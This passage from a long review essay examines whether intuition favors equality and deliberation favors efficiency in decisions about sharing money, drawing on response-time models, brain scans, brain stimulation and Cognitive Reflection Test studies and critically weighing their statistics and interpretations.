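A more direct test is to ask some people to decide intuitively and others to deliberate, and see whether the same model describes both. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) did this with 128 people. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose between two stocks using predictions from four experts, whose past accuracy they could see. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to reflect and take their time. The deliberating group took longer, 9.2 seconds on average against 5.6, and chose the statistically best answer more often, 91 percent of the time against 87.

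The researchers then compared several models on how well they explained each person's choices, decision times and confidence. The model that fitted 59 percent of participants best was a network in which the experts' predictions and the two stocks strengthen or weaken one another until one stock comes out ahead. Most of the others seemed to add up the predictions, weighted by accuracy. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups, and the network predicted decision times and confidence better among the people who deliberated. If deliberation had meant switching to step-by-step rules, the network should have fitted these people worse.

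Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, reported a similar result when comparing people by personality instead of by the instructions they received. Among 249 people, those with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) made better choices than those with low scores, but the same network model best explained the choices of both groups.

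These findings support the general idea of a single process more than they support drift diffusion, because the network is a different kind of model and Forst and Glöckner did not test it against an accumulation model. They caution that their results do not show that intuitive and deliberate decisions always rest on identical processes. Their sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized shift in strategies, but perhaps not a smaller one. People in the intuitive group took more than 5 seconds on average, longer than the deadline in Capraro and colleagues' allocation experiment. And nobody in the stock task could fall behind another person, so the task could not cause the quick pain that Persson and Tinghög describe.

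### Is a starting bias just intuition under another name?

A defender of the dual-process account can accept most of this evidence. If people lean one way before weighing the options, and weighing them can change their minds, then the lean looks like intuition and the weighing looks like deliberation. Chen and Krajbich come close to agreeing, since they note that some people might call a predisposition an intuition and present their model as a way to unite the two views. But they deny that time pressure brings a different process into play.

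Hu, Leppänen and Franco (2025), in *Intuition in Decision Making*, use the starting point as a measure of intuition. One of their studies reanalyzed the choices of 36 people who had each played 200 dictator games and made 200 choices between gambles. On a scale from 0 at the generous threshold to 100 at the selfish one, the average starting point in the dictator games was about 61, and 32 of the 36 people leaned selfish. If the starting point is intuition, intuition in this small group favored neither equality nor generosity. People's starting points also moved further from the middle in the second half of the experiment, although they received no feedback, so part of the lean may be a habit that forms during the task.

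Hu and colleagues argue that the starting point is a valid measure of intuition because their model closely reproduces people's choices and decision times. But a good fit shows only that people start out leaning toward one option, which could equally come from habit, expectations or where they look first. Hu and colleagues also found at first that people relied more on intuition when dividing money than when gambling, but the difference disappeared when they used a measure that accounted for people's overall preferences.

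A more basic difficulty is that a starting bias exists before a person has taken in the payoffs. In the six-choice task, for example, a participant might learn that one option is always (10, 10) and lean toward it before reading the other. But the intuition that Persson and Tinghög describe is a reaction to the payoffs. An accumulation model would have to represent that reaction as a drift that starts toward equality and later turns toward the larger total. The starting point may therefore be a poor way to represent a dislike of being behind. In *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism* (2023), which recorded brain waves while people made allocation choices, the starting point did not differ significantly between choosers who were ahead and choosers who were behind. Those who were behind gave the other person's payoff less weight and needed more evidence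 to decide.

Defenders of dual-process theories also object that the critique of response times applies to only some of them. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, agreed that a fast answer is not necessarily intuitive and noted that dual-process theorists had long warned against assuming it is. In their own theory, people deliberate when they notice that two initial responses conflict. They cite puzzles in which a personality sketch suggests that someone is a doctor, while the statistics make it almost certain that the person is a nurse. People took about 5 seconds longer to give the stereotypical answer when the statistics contradicted it. Making the statistics less extreme shrank this delay but did not change how long people took to give the statistical answer. Pennycook and colleagues think that a simple accumulation model has trouble explaining that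 asymmetry. The evidence comes from reasoning problems, though, and the conflict between (10, 10) and (10, 18) may not work in the same way.

### What could separate the two views

Researchers can use choices and response times to test some versions of the dual-process account. If hurried people followed a fixed habit, the amounts on the screen would hardly matter. Chen and Krajbich found that even with a 2-second limit, people answered faster when they had a stronger preference, so they were evidently still weighing the payoffs. This rules out a rigid habit but not an emotional reaction, because a bigger gap between payoffs should also provoke a stronger emotion.

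Another test is whether the weight people give to each consideration changes with time. A second process should give some considerations more weight early on, while a single process with a biased start should keep the weights constant and change only the amount of evidence people require. Teoh and colleagues estimated both the weights and the evidence thresholds. Time pressure mainly lowered the thresholds, but it also raised the weight people gave to their own payoff and to fairness, which is some support for the dual-process account. However, the changes in weights did not explain which people became more or less generous.

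Experimenters could also try to shift people's starting points. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which these shifted when one kind of option became better on average. If equality is only a learned starting point, a long run of choices in which the larger total also pays the chooser more should weaken it. If people instead spontaneously dislike being behind, that dislike should reappear as soon as the chooser is behind again. So far the experiments on equality and efficiency have used only a handful of choices per person, too few to estimate anyone's starting point or track how it changes.

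Response times could also help if researchers fit both kinds of model to the same data, as *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* (2020) did for choices that depend on memory. A fast process and a slow one could produce two peaks in the distribution of response times. Chen and Krajbich saw no second peak, which is evidence against one dual-process model but not against those in which the two processes overlap. Another test could use revised answers, like those Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys collected.

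## What brain scans show about equality and efficiency

Most researchers who have compared brain activity when people choose equality and when they choose efficiency use *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI). Active nerve cells draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change a few seconds later. Researchers then look for regions whose signal varies across choices with some quantity, such as the amount of money at stake.

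### Taking meals from orphans

In *The Right and the Good*, Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008) scanned people's brains while they made trade-offs between equality and efficiency for others. They recruited 26 college-educated adults through Craigslist and could use the scans of 24. Participants read short biographies of 60 children at an orphanage in Uganda. Each child started with 24 meals funded by the researchers, and participants had to decide which children would lose some. The decisions were real, and the orphanage received $2,279 in total.

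Each time, participants chose between taking meals from one child and taking meals from two others. On the screen, a ball rolled toward a lever that pointed at one of the two groups, and a number beside each child's photograph showed how many meals that child could lose. Participants watched for 7.5 seconds and then had 3.5 seconds in which they could flip the lever. The ball then hit one of the groups, and a final screen showed the losses. Because the scene unfolded slowly, the researchers could examine the brain signal at each stage separately.

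The single child stood to lose 15, 19 or 23 meals. The pair together stood to lose the same number, or 1 or 3 more, and the loss was either split almost evenly or fell mostly on one of them. These variations produced 18 different choices.

To describe what people wanted, Hsu and colleagues used the formula

U = M − α · G.

M is the total number of meals, so taking 23 meals gives an M of −23. G is the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Here α measures how much a person dislikes inequality among other people. It differs from Fehr and Schmidt's α because the chooser neither gains nor loses any meals. In this experiment, G is two-thirds of the share of the loss that falls on the hardest-hit child, so it is 2/3 when one child bears the whole loss and 1/3 when two children lose equal amounts. The table compares taking 23 meals from one child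 with the six alternatives.

| Meals taken from the pair | Extra meals lost | G for the pair | Taking from the pair is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 0 | 0.35 | α > 0 |
| 20 and 3 | 0 | 0.58 | α > 0 |
| 12 and 12 | 1 | 0.33 | α > 3 |
| 21 and 3 | 1 | 0.58 | α > 12 |
| 13 and 13 | 3 | 0.33 | α > 9 |
| 21 and 5 | 3 | 0.54 | α > 23.4 |

The estimate of α for the whole group was 6.95. A person with that α would give up about 2.3 meals to split a loss evenly between two children instead of taking it all from one. The formula therefore predicts that this person would take 12 meals from each child but not 13.

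People's choices were close to evenly divided. When the alternative was taking 23 meals from one child, 46 percent took 13 from each of the pair and 38 percent took 21 from one and 5 from the other. Anen's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Neural Correlates of Economic and Moral Decision-Making* (2007), gives the figures for all 18 choices. Participants took from the single child 27 percent of the time when that saved no meals, 53 percent when it saved one, and 65 percent when it saved three. In the University of Illinois press release *Justice in the brain*, Hsu described participants as overwhelmingly preferring equity to efficiency, but the thesis figures do not support this.

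Participants' choices could also reflect motives other than equality and efficiency. In all 18 choices, the hardest-hit child lost less if the participant took from the pair, so that option fit both equality and maximin, the rule of protecting the worst-off. Taking from the single child always hurt one child instead of two, so a person who wanted to hurt as few children as possible would make the efficient choice without adding up any meals.

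### What the scanner picked up

Activity in the *putamen*, deep in the brain, tracked M, the total number of meals under the option the participant chose. Activity in the *insula*, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temples, tracked inequality. It was higher when the participant picked the more equal option. At the moment the participant flipped the lever, it did not vary significantly with the difference in meals.

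Activity in the caudate and the neighboring septal region tracked U, a measure that combines equality and efficiency. The cluster contained only 42 voxels, the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. Of these, 24 were in the caudate and 13 in the septal area, and Hsu and colleagues could not tell which region was responsible. According to the University of Illinois, the insula and putamen responded early, and the caudate responded when the ball reached the children.

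Hsu and colleagues then compared the brain responses with each participant's own α. In people who were more averse to inequality, the insula signal depended more strongly on how equal their choice was, with correlations of −0.36 on the left and −0.41 on the right. (They are negative because the signal falls as inequality rises.) The putamen showed almost no such link. The supplement lists p-values of 0.044 and 0.023 for the insula as two-tailed, meaning that they allow for chance results in either direction. For 24 people, however, those are the one-tailed values for correlations of this size, and the two-tailed values would be about 0.09 and 0.05. The evidence linking insula activity to personal taste for equality is therefore weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

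From these results, Hsu and colleagues concluded that the sense of fairness is rooted in emotion, as moral sentimentalist philosophers had argued. They read the insula signal as a negative feeling that arises when a social norm is about to be violated and pushes people toward the fairer option. They conceded that fMRI cannot establish this causal claim.

### From an active region to a mental process

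Their conclusion depends on *reverse inference*, which means reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental process behind it. This inference is weaker when other processes also activate the region. Suppose the insula were active in 80 percent of tasks that stir emotion and 40 percent of tasks that do not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a task was emotional should raise that estimate to only 67 percent after seeing the insula active.

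The insula is active in many situations. According to the University of Illinois release, these include hunger, drug cravings, anger, fear, disgust and happiness, and the region is important for awareness of the body as well as for emotion. Hsu and colleagues add that it responds to financial risk. They found activity further back in the insula than earlier studies of unfairness had, and could only speculate about why. They noted that the rear part is unusually active in people with social anxiety.

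The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If insula activity reflected distress at an unequal outcome, one would expect more of it when a participant chose the unequal option, but there was less. Hsu and colleagues answer with a comparison to the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In scans by Sanfey and colleagues in 2003, unfair offers produced more insula activity, and people with more of it were more likely to reject the offer. Rejection leads to an equal outcome, (0, 0). On this reading, the feeling comes before the choice and drives it. This explanation is coherent, but Zaki and Mitchell (2011) reported the opposite pattern, with more activity in the front of the insula when people made inequitable choices. If more activity for equal choices and more activity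 for unequal ones both count as signs of distress at inequality, the theory is hard to refute.

The caudate raises the same difficulty. Anen also analyzed 18 choices in which participants gave meals instead of taking them. In the taking choices, the caudate was more active when the chosen option had the higher U, which Anen interpreted as a response to reward. In the giving choices, it was more active when the participant chose the more unequal option, and Anen suggested that it was responding to something like punishment. Earlier research supports both interpretations, but because the caudate can respond to reward or punishment, its activity is weak evidence of what a participant felt. In a different task, *Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes of projecting oneself* found more caudate activity when people made decisions about equality than about a lottery.

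The regions' roles are also less distinct than the main result suggests. Anen found that when the options first appeared, the insula was more active the *smaller* the difference in meals between them, whether participants were giving or taking, so it did respond to efficiency at that stage. Anen's summary of the important regions lists the insula, the caudate and the thalamus, but not the putamen. Anen looked at the difference in meals between the two options, while the putamen result concerns the total under the chosen option.

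Even if activity in the insula reflects an emotional response to inequality, the scans do not support the dual-process claim that people have to reason their way to efficiency. The putamen is best known for its part in movement and in learning about rewards, and researchers do not treat it as a marker of deliberation. Its activity fits the idea that people find saving meals rewarding just as well as the idea that they calculate the total.

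Regions that researchers associate with control and reasoning were active at some point during the task, but Hsu and colleagues say that these regions did not significantly track equality or efficiency. In their tables, however, the strongest correlate of inequality when the options first appeared was a cluster in Brodmann area 10, at the front of the brain, which they had listed among the areas for executive control. When participants could flip the lever, the strongest correlate of the number of meals was in the cingulate gyrus, part of which helps monitor conflict. These clusters may not overlap with the control regions they meant, but there is little sign that control is specific to either equality or efficiency.

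The experiment also did not separate quick responses from slow ones. All participants had the same 11 seconds, with no tight deadline and no cognitive load. Because they received no meals themselves, they could not feel the pain of getting less than someone else, the emotion central to Persson and Tinghög's account.

Other scans have led researchers to the opposite conclusion about emotion. The University of Chicago's *Brain scans link concern for justice with reason, not emotion* describes a study, led by the psychologist Jean Decety, of people who react especially strongly to unfair treatment. The researchers concluded that reason sways such people more than emotion does.

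### Does activity in a control region mean self-control?

A similar problem affects the prediction that control regions should be active when people accept less than others for the sake of a larger total. The most relevant region is the *dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. It tends to be active when people choose generously or eat healthily, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that people are suppressing a selfish or greedy impulse. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* (Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable, 2022) offers an explanation that doesn't require suppression.

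They used the drift diffusion model and assumed that activity in the region reflects how far the evidence has moved from its starting point, added up over the decision. People usually take longer to choose an option that goes against what they care about most, so those choices produce more total activity. Someone who cares mostly about their own money should therefore show more activity when they choose generously, but this difference should shrink or reverse if they come to care more about the other person. If the region instead held back selfishness, trying to be generous should increase its activity during generous choices.

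Hutcherson and colleagues tested this on existing scans. In one data set, 51 men each chose 180 times between $50 for both people and a split that gave one of them more than $50 and the other $50 or less. On average, the men weighted their own payoff more than twice as heavily as the other person's. As predicted, the region was more active when they chose generously, and this difference was smaller for men who gave the other person's payoff relatively more weight (a correlation of −0.31).

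In a second data set, 49 people made similar choices under three instructions: respond naturally, focus on doing the right thing, or focus on their partner's feelings. Generous choices again produced more activity under the natural instruction, but not under the other two. There, selfish choices produced slightly more, though that could have been due to chance. The researchers found much the same when people had to concentrate on health while choosing between foods.

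For the choice between (10, 10) and (10, 18), this means that extra prefrontal activity when a person takes the larger total would show only that the person's preferences lean toward equality, not that a separate deliberate process had overruled a quick one. Someone who cares mainly about the total should show the extra activity when choosing equality. The same caution applies to brain activity recorded when the two principles conflict. According to *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types of Pro-social Behavior*, a review, a network of prefrontal regions becomes more active during such conflicts. *Racial Ingroup Bias and Efficiency Consideration Influence Distributive Decisions*, a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, concluded that they take up more mental resources. Neither finding shows which option requires the extra effort.

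The evidence for this alternative is also limited. It concerns one rear portion of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and Hutcherson and colleagues had found in the same data that another area further forward follows people's goals and may help them change their priorities. Some of the model's predictions also failed. For instance, when the tastier food was also the healthier one, the model predicted clearly more activity for unhealthy choices, but the scans showed hardly any difference. None of the experiments directly set equality against efficiency.

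### Being ahead, being behind and dividing other people's money

If the intuition is a dislike of being behind, the brain should respond differently when the chooser is behind than when they are ahead. The review of prosocial behavior describes an experiment in which one of two people received money at the start. Regions linked to reward then responded more to payments to the other person in those who were ahead, and more to payments to themselves in those who were behind. In both groups, these regions responded more to payments that narrowed the gap. Zaki and Mitchell similarly found that equitable choices engaged regions that represent how much people value things, even when the choice cost the participants money. These results suggest that equality is rewarding, but they do not show that the preference for it is intuitive, since people can also value things they have thought hard about.

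Researchers have had more trouble locating control in the brain. Christian, Kapetaniou and Soutschek (2023) explain in *Causal roles of prefrontal and temporo-parietal theta oscillations for inequity aversion* that some imaging studies found the right lateral prefrontal cortex more active when people were ahead, while others found it more active when they were behind. Gao and colleagues (2018) found more activity when people were ahead, which fits Persson and Tinghög's suggestion that a dislike of being ahead takes higher-level thinking, but the contrary results do not.

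Dividing money between strangers reveals motives that don't show up in a two-person game. In *Neurocomputational evidence that conflicting prosocial motives guide distributive justice*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) scanned participants who saw a random split between two strangers, such as 15 yuan for one and 3 for the other, and had to choose one of two alternatives to replace it. Some choices were between (14, 4) and (10, 8). Others were between (14, 4) and (8, 10), which has the same gap as (10, 8) but makes the richer stranger the poorer one. Participants chose the more equal alternative 78 percent of the time when it kept the same stranger richer and 38 percent when it did not. They also chose it less often when it took more money from the richer stranger. So besides disliking inequality, people disliked harming someone and reversing who was richer.

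According to the University of Zurich's *Conflicting Motives Govern Sense of Fairness*, activity in the striatum was associated with inequality, and activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was associated with harm. In participants who were especially reluctant to harm others, activity in the two regions was more closely coordinated. The harm signal may weaken the inequality signal, but Christian Ruff, one of the researchers, said this needed confirmation.

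The total is always 18 yuan in these examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about efficiency, but it does help interpret the orphanage study. Activity in the putamen tracked the number of meals in that study. The putamen is part of the striatum, where activity tracked inequality in this experiment, so striatal activity does not specifically indicate either principle. Reluctance to harm, which Li and colleagues measured separately, could also have affected both options in the orphanage study, because every choice took food from a child.

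### Changing the brain's activity

Brain scans show which activity accompanies a choice. To test whether that activity affects the choice, researchers alter it by sending magnetic pulses or weak electric currents through the scalp and see whether people choose differently.

Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of people who received offers in the ultimatum game. These people rejected unfair offers less often, although they still judged them to be very unfair. Apparently they needed this region to turn down money for the sake of fairness, which suggests that acting on a sense of fairness can take control. This is a problem for the idea that people default to equality when control fails. Less control also led to more efficient outcomes in this game, because accepting an unfair offer preserves the total while rejecting it leaves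 both players with nothing. The reason is probably self-interest, since accepting also pays the person more. People may also reject offers to punish the proposer, not only to make the outcome equal.

The effect also depends on the game. Hutcherson and colleagues cite evidence that electrically disrupting the region makes people follow fairness norms less in games like the ultimatum game, but makes them more generous in the dictator game, where nobody can retaliate. If the region's role is to restrain impulses, the impulse would have to be selfish in one game and generous in the other.

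Christian and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the trade-off because it varied efficiency (the total number of coins) separately from inequality (the gap between the two people). In each of 96 choices, participants had 4 seconds to choose between 10 coins for each person and an unequal split such as (18, 12) or (6, 12). While participants chose, the researchers applied a weak alternating current to the scalp at 6 cycles per second, which matches a natural brain rhythm called *theta*, or at 20 cycles per second, or only pretended to apply it. Thirty people received the current over the *right temporoparietal junction*, a region behind the ear that helps people take another person's perspective, and another thirty received it over the right lateral prefrontal cortex.

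Theta stimulation of the temporoparietal junction made people more averse to inequality when they were ahead. The effect when they were behind was not significantly different. The stimulation also made participants better at picking out objects from another person's point of view. This improvement statistically accounted for part of the change in their choices, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). This fits the proposal that people dislike being ahead because they imagine the other person's situation. In *Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2017) also found fairer distributions after stimulating this region on both sides of the head, whichever way the current ran. Since the two directions should have opposite effects on each side, it is hard to say what the region was contributing.

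Theta stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex, by contrast, made people's choices depend more strongly on the total number of coins when they were behind than when they were ahead. Christian and colleagues had predicted something similar because they thought the region helps people control their negative reaction to getting less than others. This is the strongest brain evidence for the claim that control helps people give up equality for efficiency.

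This finding is still fragile. The estimates suggest that part of the difference arose because people cared somewhat less about the total when they were ahead, a change that could have been due to chance. The effects of theta and of the faster rhythm did not differ significantly. The researchers had also chosen a sample size suited to detecting simple effects, but this effect depended on a combination of stimulation, efficiency and who was ahead.

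A second analysis in the same paper seems to conflict with the first. Christian and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the choices and found that prefrontal theta stimulation raised α, the dislike of being behind (p = 0.02). Caring only about the total means an α of −1/2, so a higher α moves people away from efficiency. The two results could both hold if stimulation made people more sensitive to the total, so that they refused more of the wasteful splits and accepted more of the generous ones. Christian and colleagues prefer the first analysis because Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no separate term for efficiency. But if stimulating a control region simply helped people overcome their dislike of being behind, α should have fallen.

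## Whether people who reflect more choose efficiency

If deliberation leads people to choose the larger total, people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) should choose it more often than people who score low. To check this, researchers let participants divide money without a deadline, then give them the test's puzzles and compare the choices of high and low scorers.

### Students in California and Madrid

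Corgnet and colleagues did this twice, using the seven-puzzle version of the test. At Chapman University in California, 150 students made four choices between $2 each and an unequal split. In Madrid, 158 students made the six choices with an equal split of €10 each. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of taking the unequal option for each extra puzzle a student solved, after adjusting for gender. An asterisk marks changes statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

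| Unequal option in Madrid | Change per puzzle | Nearest equivalent in California | Change per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | −3.1 | (2, 1) | −2.9* |
| (16, 4) | +4.0 | (3, 1) | −1.6 |
| (10, 18) | +4.7 | (2, 4) | +8.3* |
| (11, 19) | +4.9* | (3, 5) | +7.3* |
| (12, 4) | +4.2 | none | |
| (8, 16) | −1.1 | none | |

High scorers were more willing to let the stranger get ahead when it cost them nothing. In California, nearly 80 percent of students with above-median scores chose (2, 4), compared with 42 percent of the others. In Madrid, 68 percent of high scorers and 48 percent of low scorers chose (10, 18). High scorers were also less likely to hurt the stranger for no gain. In California, the chance of choosing (2, 1) fell from roughly 24 percent for someone who solved no puzzles to 4 percent for someone who solved all seven.

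The link between reflection and efficiency disappeared when the efficient choice cost the chooser money. In Madrid, 15 percent of high scorers and 16 percent of low scorers gave up €2 so that the stranger could gain €6, as in (8, 16). High scorers were slightly more likely to take (12, 4), which lowered the total, though this difference could be due to chance. Someone who cared mainly about the total would have given up the €2 and turned down (12, 4).

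Self-interest alone does not explain the results either, because a purely selfish person has no reason to prefer (10, 18) to (10, 10). Corgnet and colleagues describe the typical high scorer as mildly altruistic, helping others when it costs little or nothing. In Madrid, 35 percent of high scorers and 15 percent of low scorers chose exactly A, B, B, B, B, A. They took the larger total in (10, 18) and (11, 19), but put their own payoff first when it conflicted with the larger total.

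Low scorers varied more, with some strongly averse to inequality and others spiteful, as Capraro and colleagues' broader version of the theory predicts. Compared with the mild altruists, the group with the lowest scores tended to be spiteful in California and egalitarian in Madrid.

Some of this variety may come from carelessness. Corgnet and colleagues dropped 22 Madrid students from their classification because no values of α and β fitted their six answers. They were 17 low scorers (20 percent of that group) and 5 high scorers (7 percent). Since careless answers pull percentages toward 50, they could make low scorers look both more spiteful and less efficient than they are. Carelessness could not push the share taking (2, 4) below 50 percent, but the 42 percent among California's low scorers was not significantly different from 50, so they were about evenly divided over the free choice.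 In Madrid, 61 percent of low scorers took (11, 19), so most people with an intuitive style there did not insist on equality.

### Varying the price of generosity

Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, varied the cost of being generous. Ninety-eight students in Rome each divided money with a passive recipient in 24 situations by moving a slider between two allocations. They later answered the three original CRT puzzles. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara called students reflective if they got at least two puzzles right (40 students) and impulsive if they gave at least two of the tempting wrong answers (49 students).

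In ten situations, the chooser had to give up money to raise the recipient's payoff. Reflective students gave 7.9 percent of the most they could have given, and impulsive students gave 11.5 percent. In four other situations, giving did not change the chooser's own payoff, and reflective students gave more than impulsive students, 74 percent compared with 64 percent. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the larger one was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

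In five more situations, the two payoffs rose and fell together. Both groups went about 95 percent of the way to the highest payoffs, so impulsive students did not sacrifice efficiency there. In Madrid, by contrast, 39 percent of low scorers refused (11, 19). The difference may arise because the six-choice task always offers an exactly equal split as the alternative, which makes equality an obvious choice.

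When Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the ten costly situations, impulsive students disliked inequality, while the reflective students' α and β were not significantly different from zero. Cueva, Iturbe Ormaetxe and colleagues, including Ponti, gave the test to almost 1,200 people across eight experiments for *Cognitive (Ir)reflection* (2015). In the published version (2016), they too report that impulsive people were more averse to inequality.

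### Online workers in the United States and India

Capraro and colleagues looked for the link outside universities, among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. Their main analysis of the CRT included only people who had made the six choices without time limits, 116 in the United States and 76 in India. The others took the test after deciding under time pressure or delay, which might have affected their scores.

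People with higher scores were more likely to be classified as efficient (p < 0.01) and less likely to be classified as equality-seeking or spiteful (p < 0.02), under both the model-based and the choice-based method. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to be classified as self-interested (p = 0.07). The analysis controlled for age and gender. The relationship between scores and classification was broadly similar in the two countries, although Indian participants were less likely to be classified as efficient.

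The exception was the choice-based measure of equality. Higher scores were associated with less equality in the United States (p < 0.01) but not in India (p = 0.56). The countries may not really differ, since a moderate link could easily go undetected with only 76 people in India, and the gap between the countries was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

Efficiency and self-interest can rise together because the typical high scorer's pattern in Madrid (A, B, B, B, B, A) counts as both. The finding that reflective people are more often "efficient" partly means that they are mildly altruistic in the way Corgnet and colleagues described. It does not show that they would give up their own money to make the total larger.

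### Intelligence, numeracy and other differences between people

High and low scorers may differ in other ways that affect how they share, such as general intelligence. Corgnet and colleagues measured intelligence in California with Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Matrix scores correlated 0.43 with CRT scores. With both scores in the same analysis, each extra CRT puzzle solved still raised the chance of taking (2, 4) by 8.4 percentage points, while the matrix score no longer predicted the choice. The researchers did not include this control in Madrid.

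Capraro and colleagues controlled for numeracy, which correlated 0.60 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). With both scores included, the CRT still predicted six of seven measures of motive, while numeracy predicted only one. The CRT did not predict the model-based measure of spite, a label that fitted only 9 percent of people. Numeracy predicted choice-based efficiency (p = 0.03), where skill at adding up payoffs would matter most.

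These controls reduce the problem but may not remove it, because a short numeracy test measures ability imperfectly. If the CRT measures some of the ability that the numeracy test missed, the CRT will look more important than it is. Correcting for this takes a much larger sample than 192 people.

Men tend to score higher on the CRT and to care more about the total payoff, while women tend to be more egalitarian. Pooled data from seven studies with 6,910 people in the United States, Spain, India and the United Kingdom suggest that differences in CRT scores explain up to 41 percent of the gender differences in social preferences. But *Gender Gap in Cognitive Reflection* attributes the gap in scores mainly to math anxiety and the mistakes it causes, not to a weaker ability to resist tempting answers. If that is right, women's lower scores do not necessarily mean that they rely more on intuition,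 or that intuition is why they divide money more equally.

Education could also produce the link between reflection and choosing efficiency. Someone who has studied economics has practiced numerical puzzles and heard many arguments for maximizing the total payoff. In Madrid, 52 percent of the students were in business and economics, compared with 29 percent in California. Corgnet and colleagues did not control for field of study, but they mention it as one possible reason why low scorers on the reflection test were more likely than high scorers to make costly sacrifices for others in Madrid but not in California.

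Students are also an unusual group. Pancotto and Righi (2021), in *Reflectivity relates differently to pro sociality in naïve and strategic subjects*, studied adults from the general population in Italy and found that reflective people were less inclined to help others, but only if they were also good at strategic reasoning. Although the study examined generosity rather than the size of the total, its result suggests that the link between reflection and sharing may vary between groups.

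In all of these experiments, people divided money before they solved the puzzles, so the earlier tasks may have affected their scores. Corgnet and colleagues separated the two with about 15 minutes of other tasks and a 10-minute break, but they could not rule out this effect. Capraro and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question asked after the choices. If low scorers failed more often, the low scorers who remained were unusually careful.

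### Does the test measure reflection?

Researchers disagree about whether the CRT measures anything more than mathematical ability. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that it does not, while Shane Frederick, who invented the test, thought it also measures a disposition to reflect. The two sides agreed on a joint experiment, reported in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). They gave 4,407 people eight CRT puzzles and eight ordinary math questions from the Graduate Record Exam, a test for admission to graduate school. Unlike the puzzles, the math questions had no tempting wrong answer.

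Scores on the CRT and the math questions correlated 0.75. The CRT was worse at predicting numeracy but better at predicting everything else, including people's beliefs and their answers to trick questions that needed little or no math. It also explained 30 percent more of the variation in choices about risk and about waiting for a larger reward.

The researchers then told people which puzzles they had gotten wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The new score predicted numeracy better than the first had, but it hardly predicted choices about risk and waiting. Once people knew where their mistakes were, the test mostly measured whether they could do the math. The first score evidently also reflected whether they noticed mistakes on their own.

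This is good evidence that the CRT captures a tendency to check one's first answer. But Meyer and colleagues did not ask anyone to share money, so they could not test whether this tendency, rather than mathematical ability, explains the link with efficiency. Researchers could test this by giving people a second chance at the puzzles in an allocation experiment, or by using puzzles that need no arithmetic. *Tell Us What You Really Think* gives the example of a runner who passes the person in second place. Many people first think the runner is now in first place, but the runner is in second.

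Other evidence suggests that high scorers do not spend more time thinking. In Glöckner and Jekel's stock-picking experiment, people with higher scores spent no longer on the puzzles or on choosing between stocks. Their scores were also unrelated to how prudent or careful they said they were, but correlated 0.62 with intelligence.

It is also unclear whether the tempting wrong answers measure intuition. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, gave 598 people six puzzles under a 30-second limit, after a compulsory 60-second wait, or with no time rule. People who had to wait gave more correct answers than those who had to hurry. Hurrying led to more mistakes of other kinds, but not to more of the tempting answers. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that the time limit may have confused people more than it made them intuitive,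 or that the tempting answers do not capture intuition well. The second possibility is a problem for Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara's impulsive group, which they defined by those answers.

### Why a trait cannot show what comes to mind first

Suppose two people with the same high score both choose (10, 18). One dislikes the idea of being behind, thinks again, and decides it would be petty to deny the stranger 8 points. The other is pleased for the stranger from the start. Only the first has overridden an impulse, but an experimenter who sees only scores and choices cannot tell them apart.

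People who reflect a lot may have concluded years ago that envy is pointless, and may now choose the larger total without thinking. In that case deliberation would have changed their values, even though their choice is now intuitive. Reflective people may also favor efficiency because of their families or the subjects they studied, without reflection having changed their minds.

High scorers' first answers can also be better. Glöckner and Jekel describe an earlier experiment in which people with high CRT scores did well on a medical probability problem even when a second task occupied their memory, so their good answers apparently did not depend on extra deliberation. By analogy, someone comfortable with numbers may see the totals in an allocation task immediately. The untimed participants in Capraro and colleagues' experiment took only 5.4 seconds per choice on average, which left little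 time to reconsider.

Choices made under time limits provide a partial test. If high scorers need time to overcome an impulse toward equality, a deadline should make them choose more like low scorers. If they think of the larger total first, a deadline should make little difference. Capraro and colleagues found that CRT scores predicted choices in the same direction in the timed and untimed groups, but the link was generally weaker in the timed groups, especially under time pressure. This fits the idea that high scorers override an impulse. However, random errors under a deadline would also weaken the link, and the timed participants took the CRT after making their choices, so the time limits may have affected their scores.

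## Whether hurried people give up efficiency for equality

To test how decision time affects people's choices, Capraro and colleagues compared the two timed groups in their experiment, to which they had randomly assigned people. One group had at most 5 seconds for each of the six choices, and the other had to wait at least 15 seconds before making each one.

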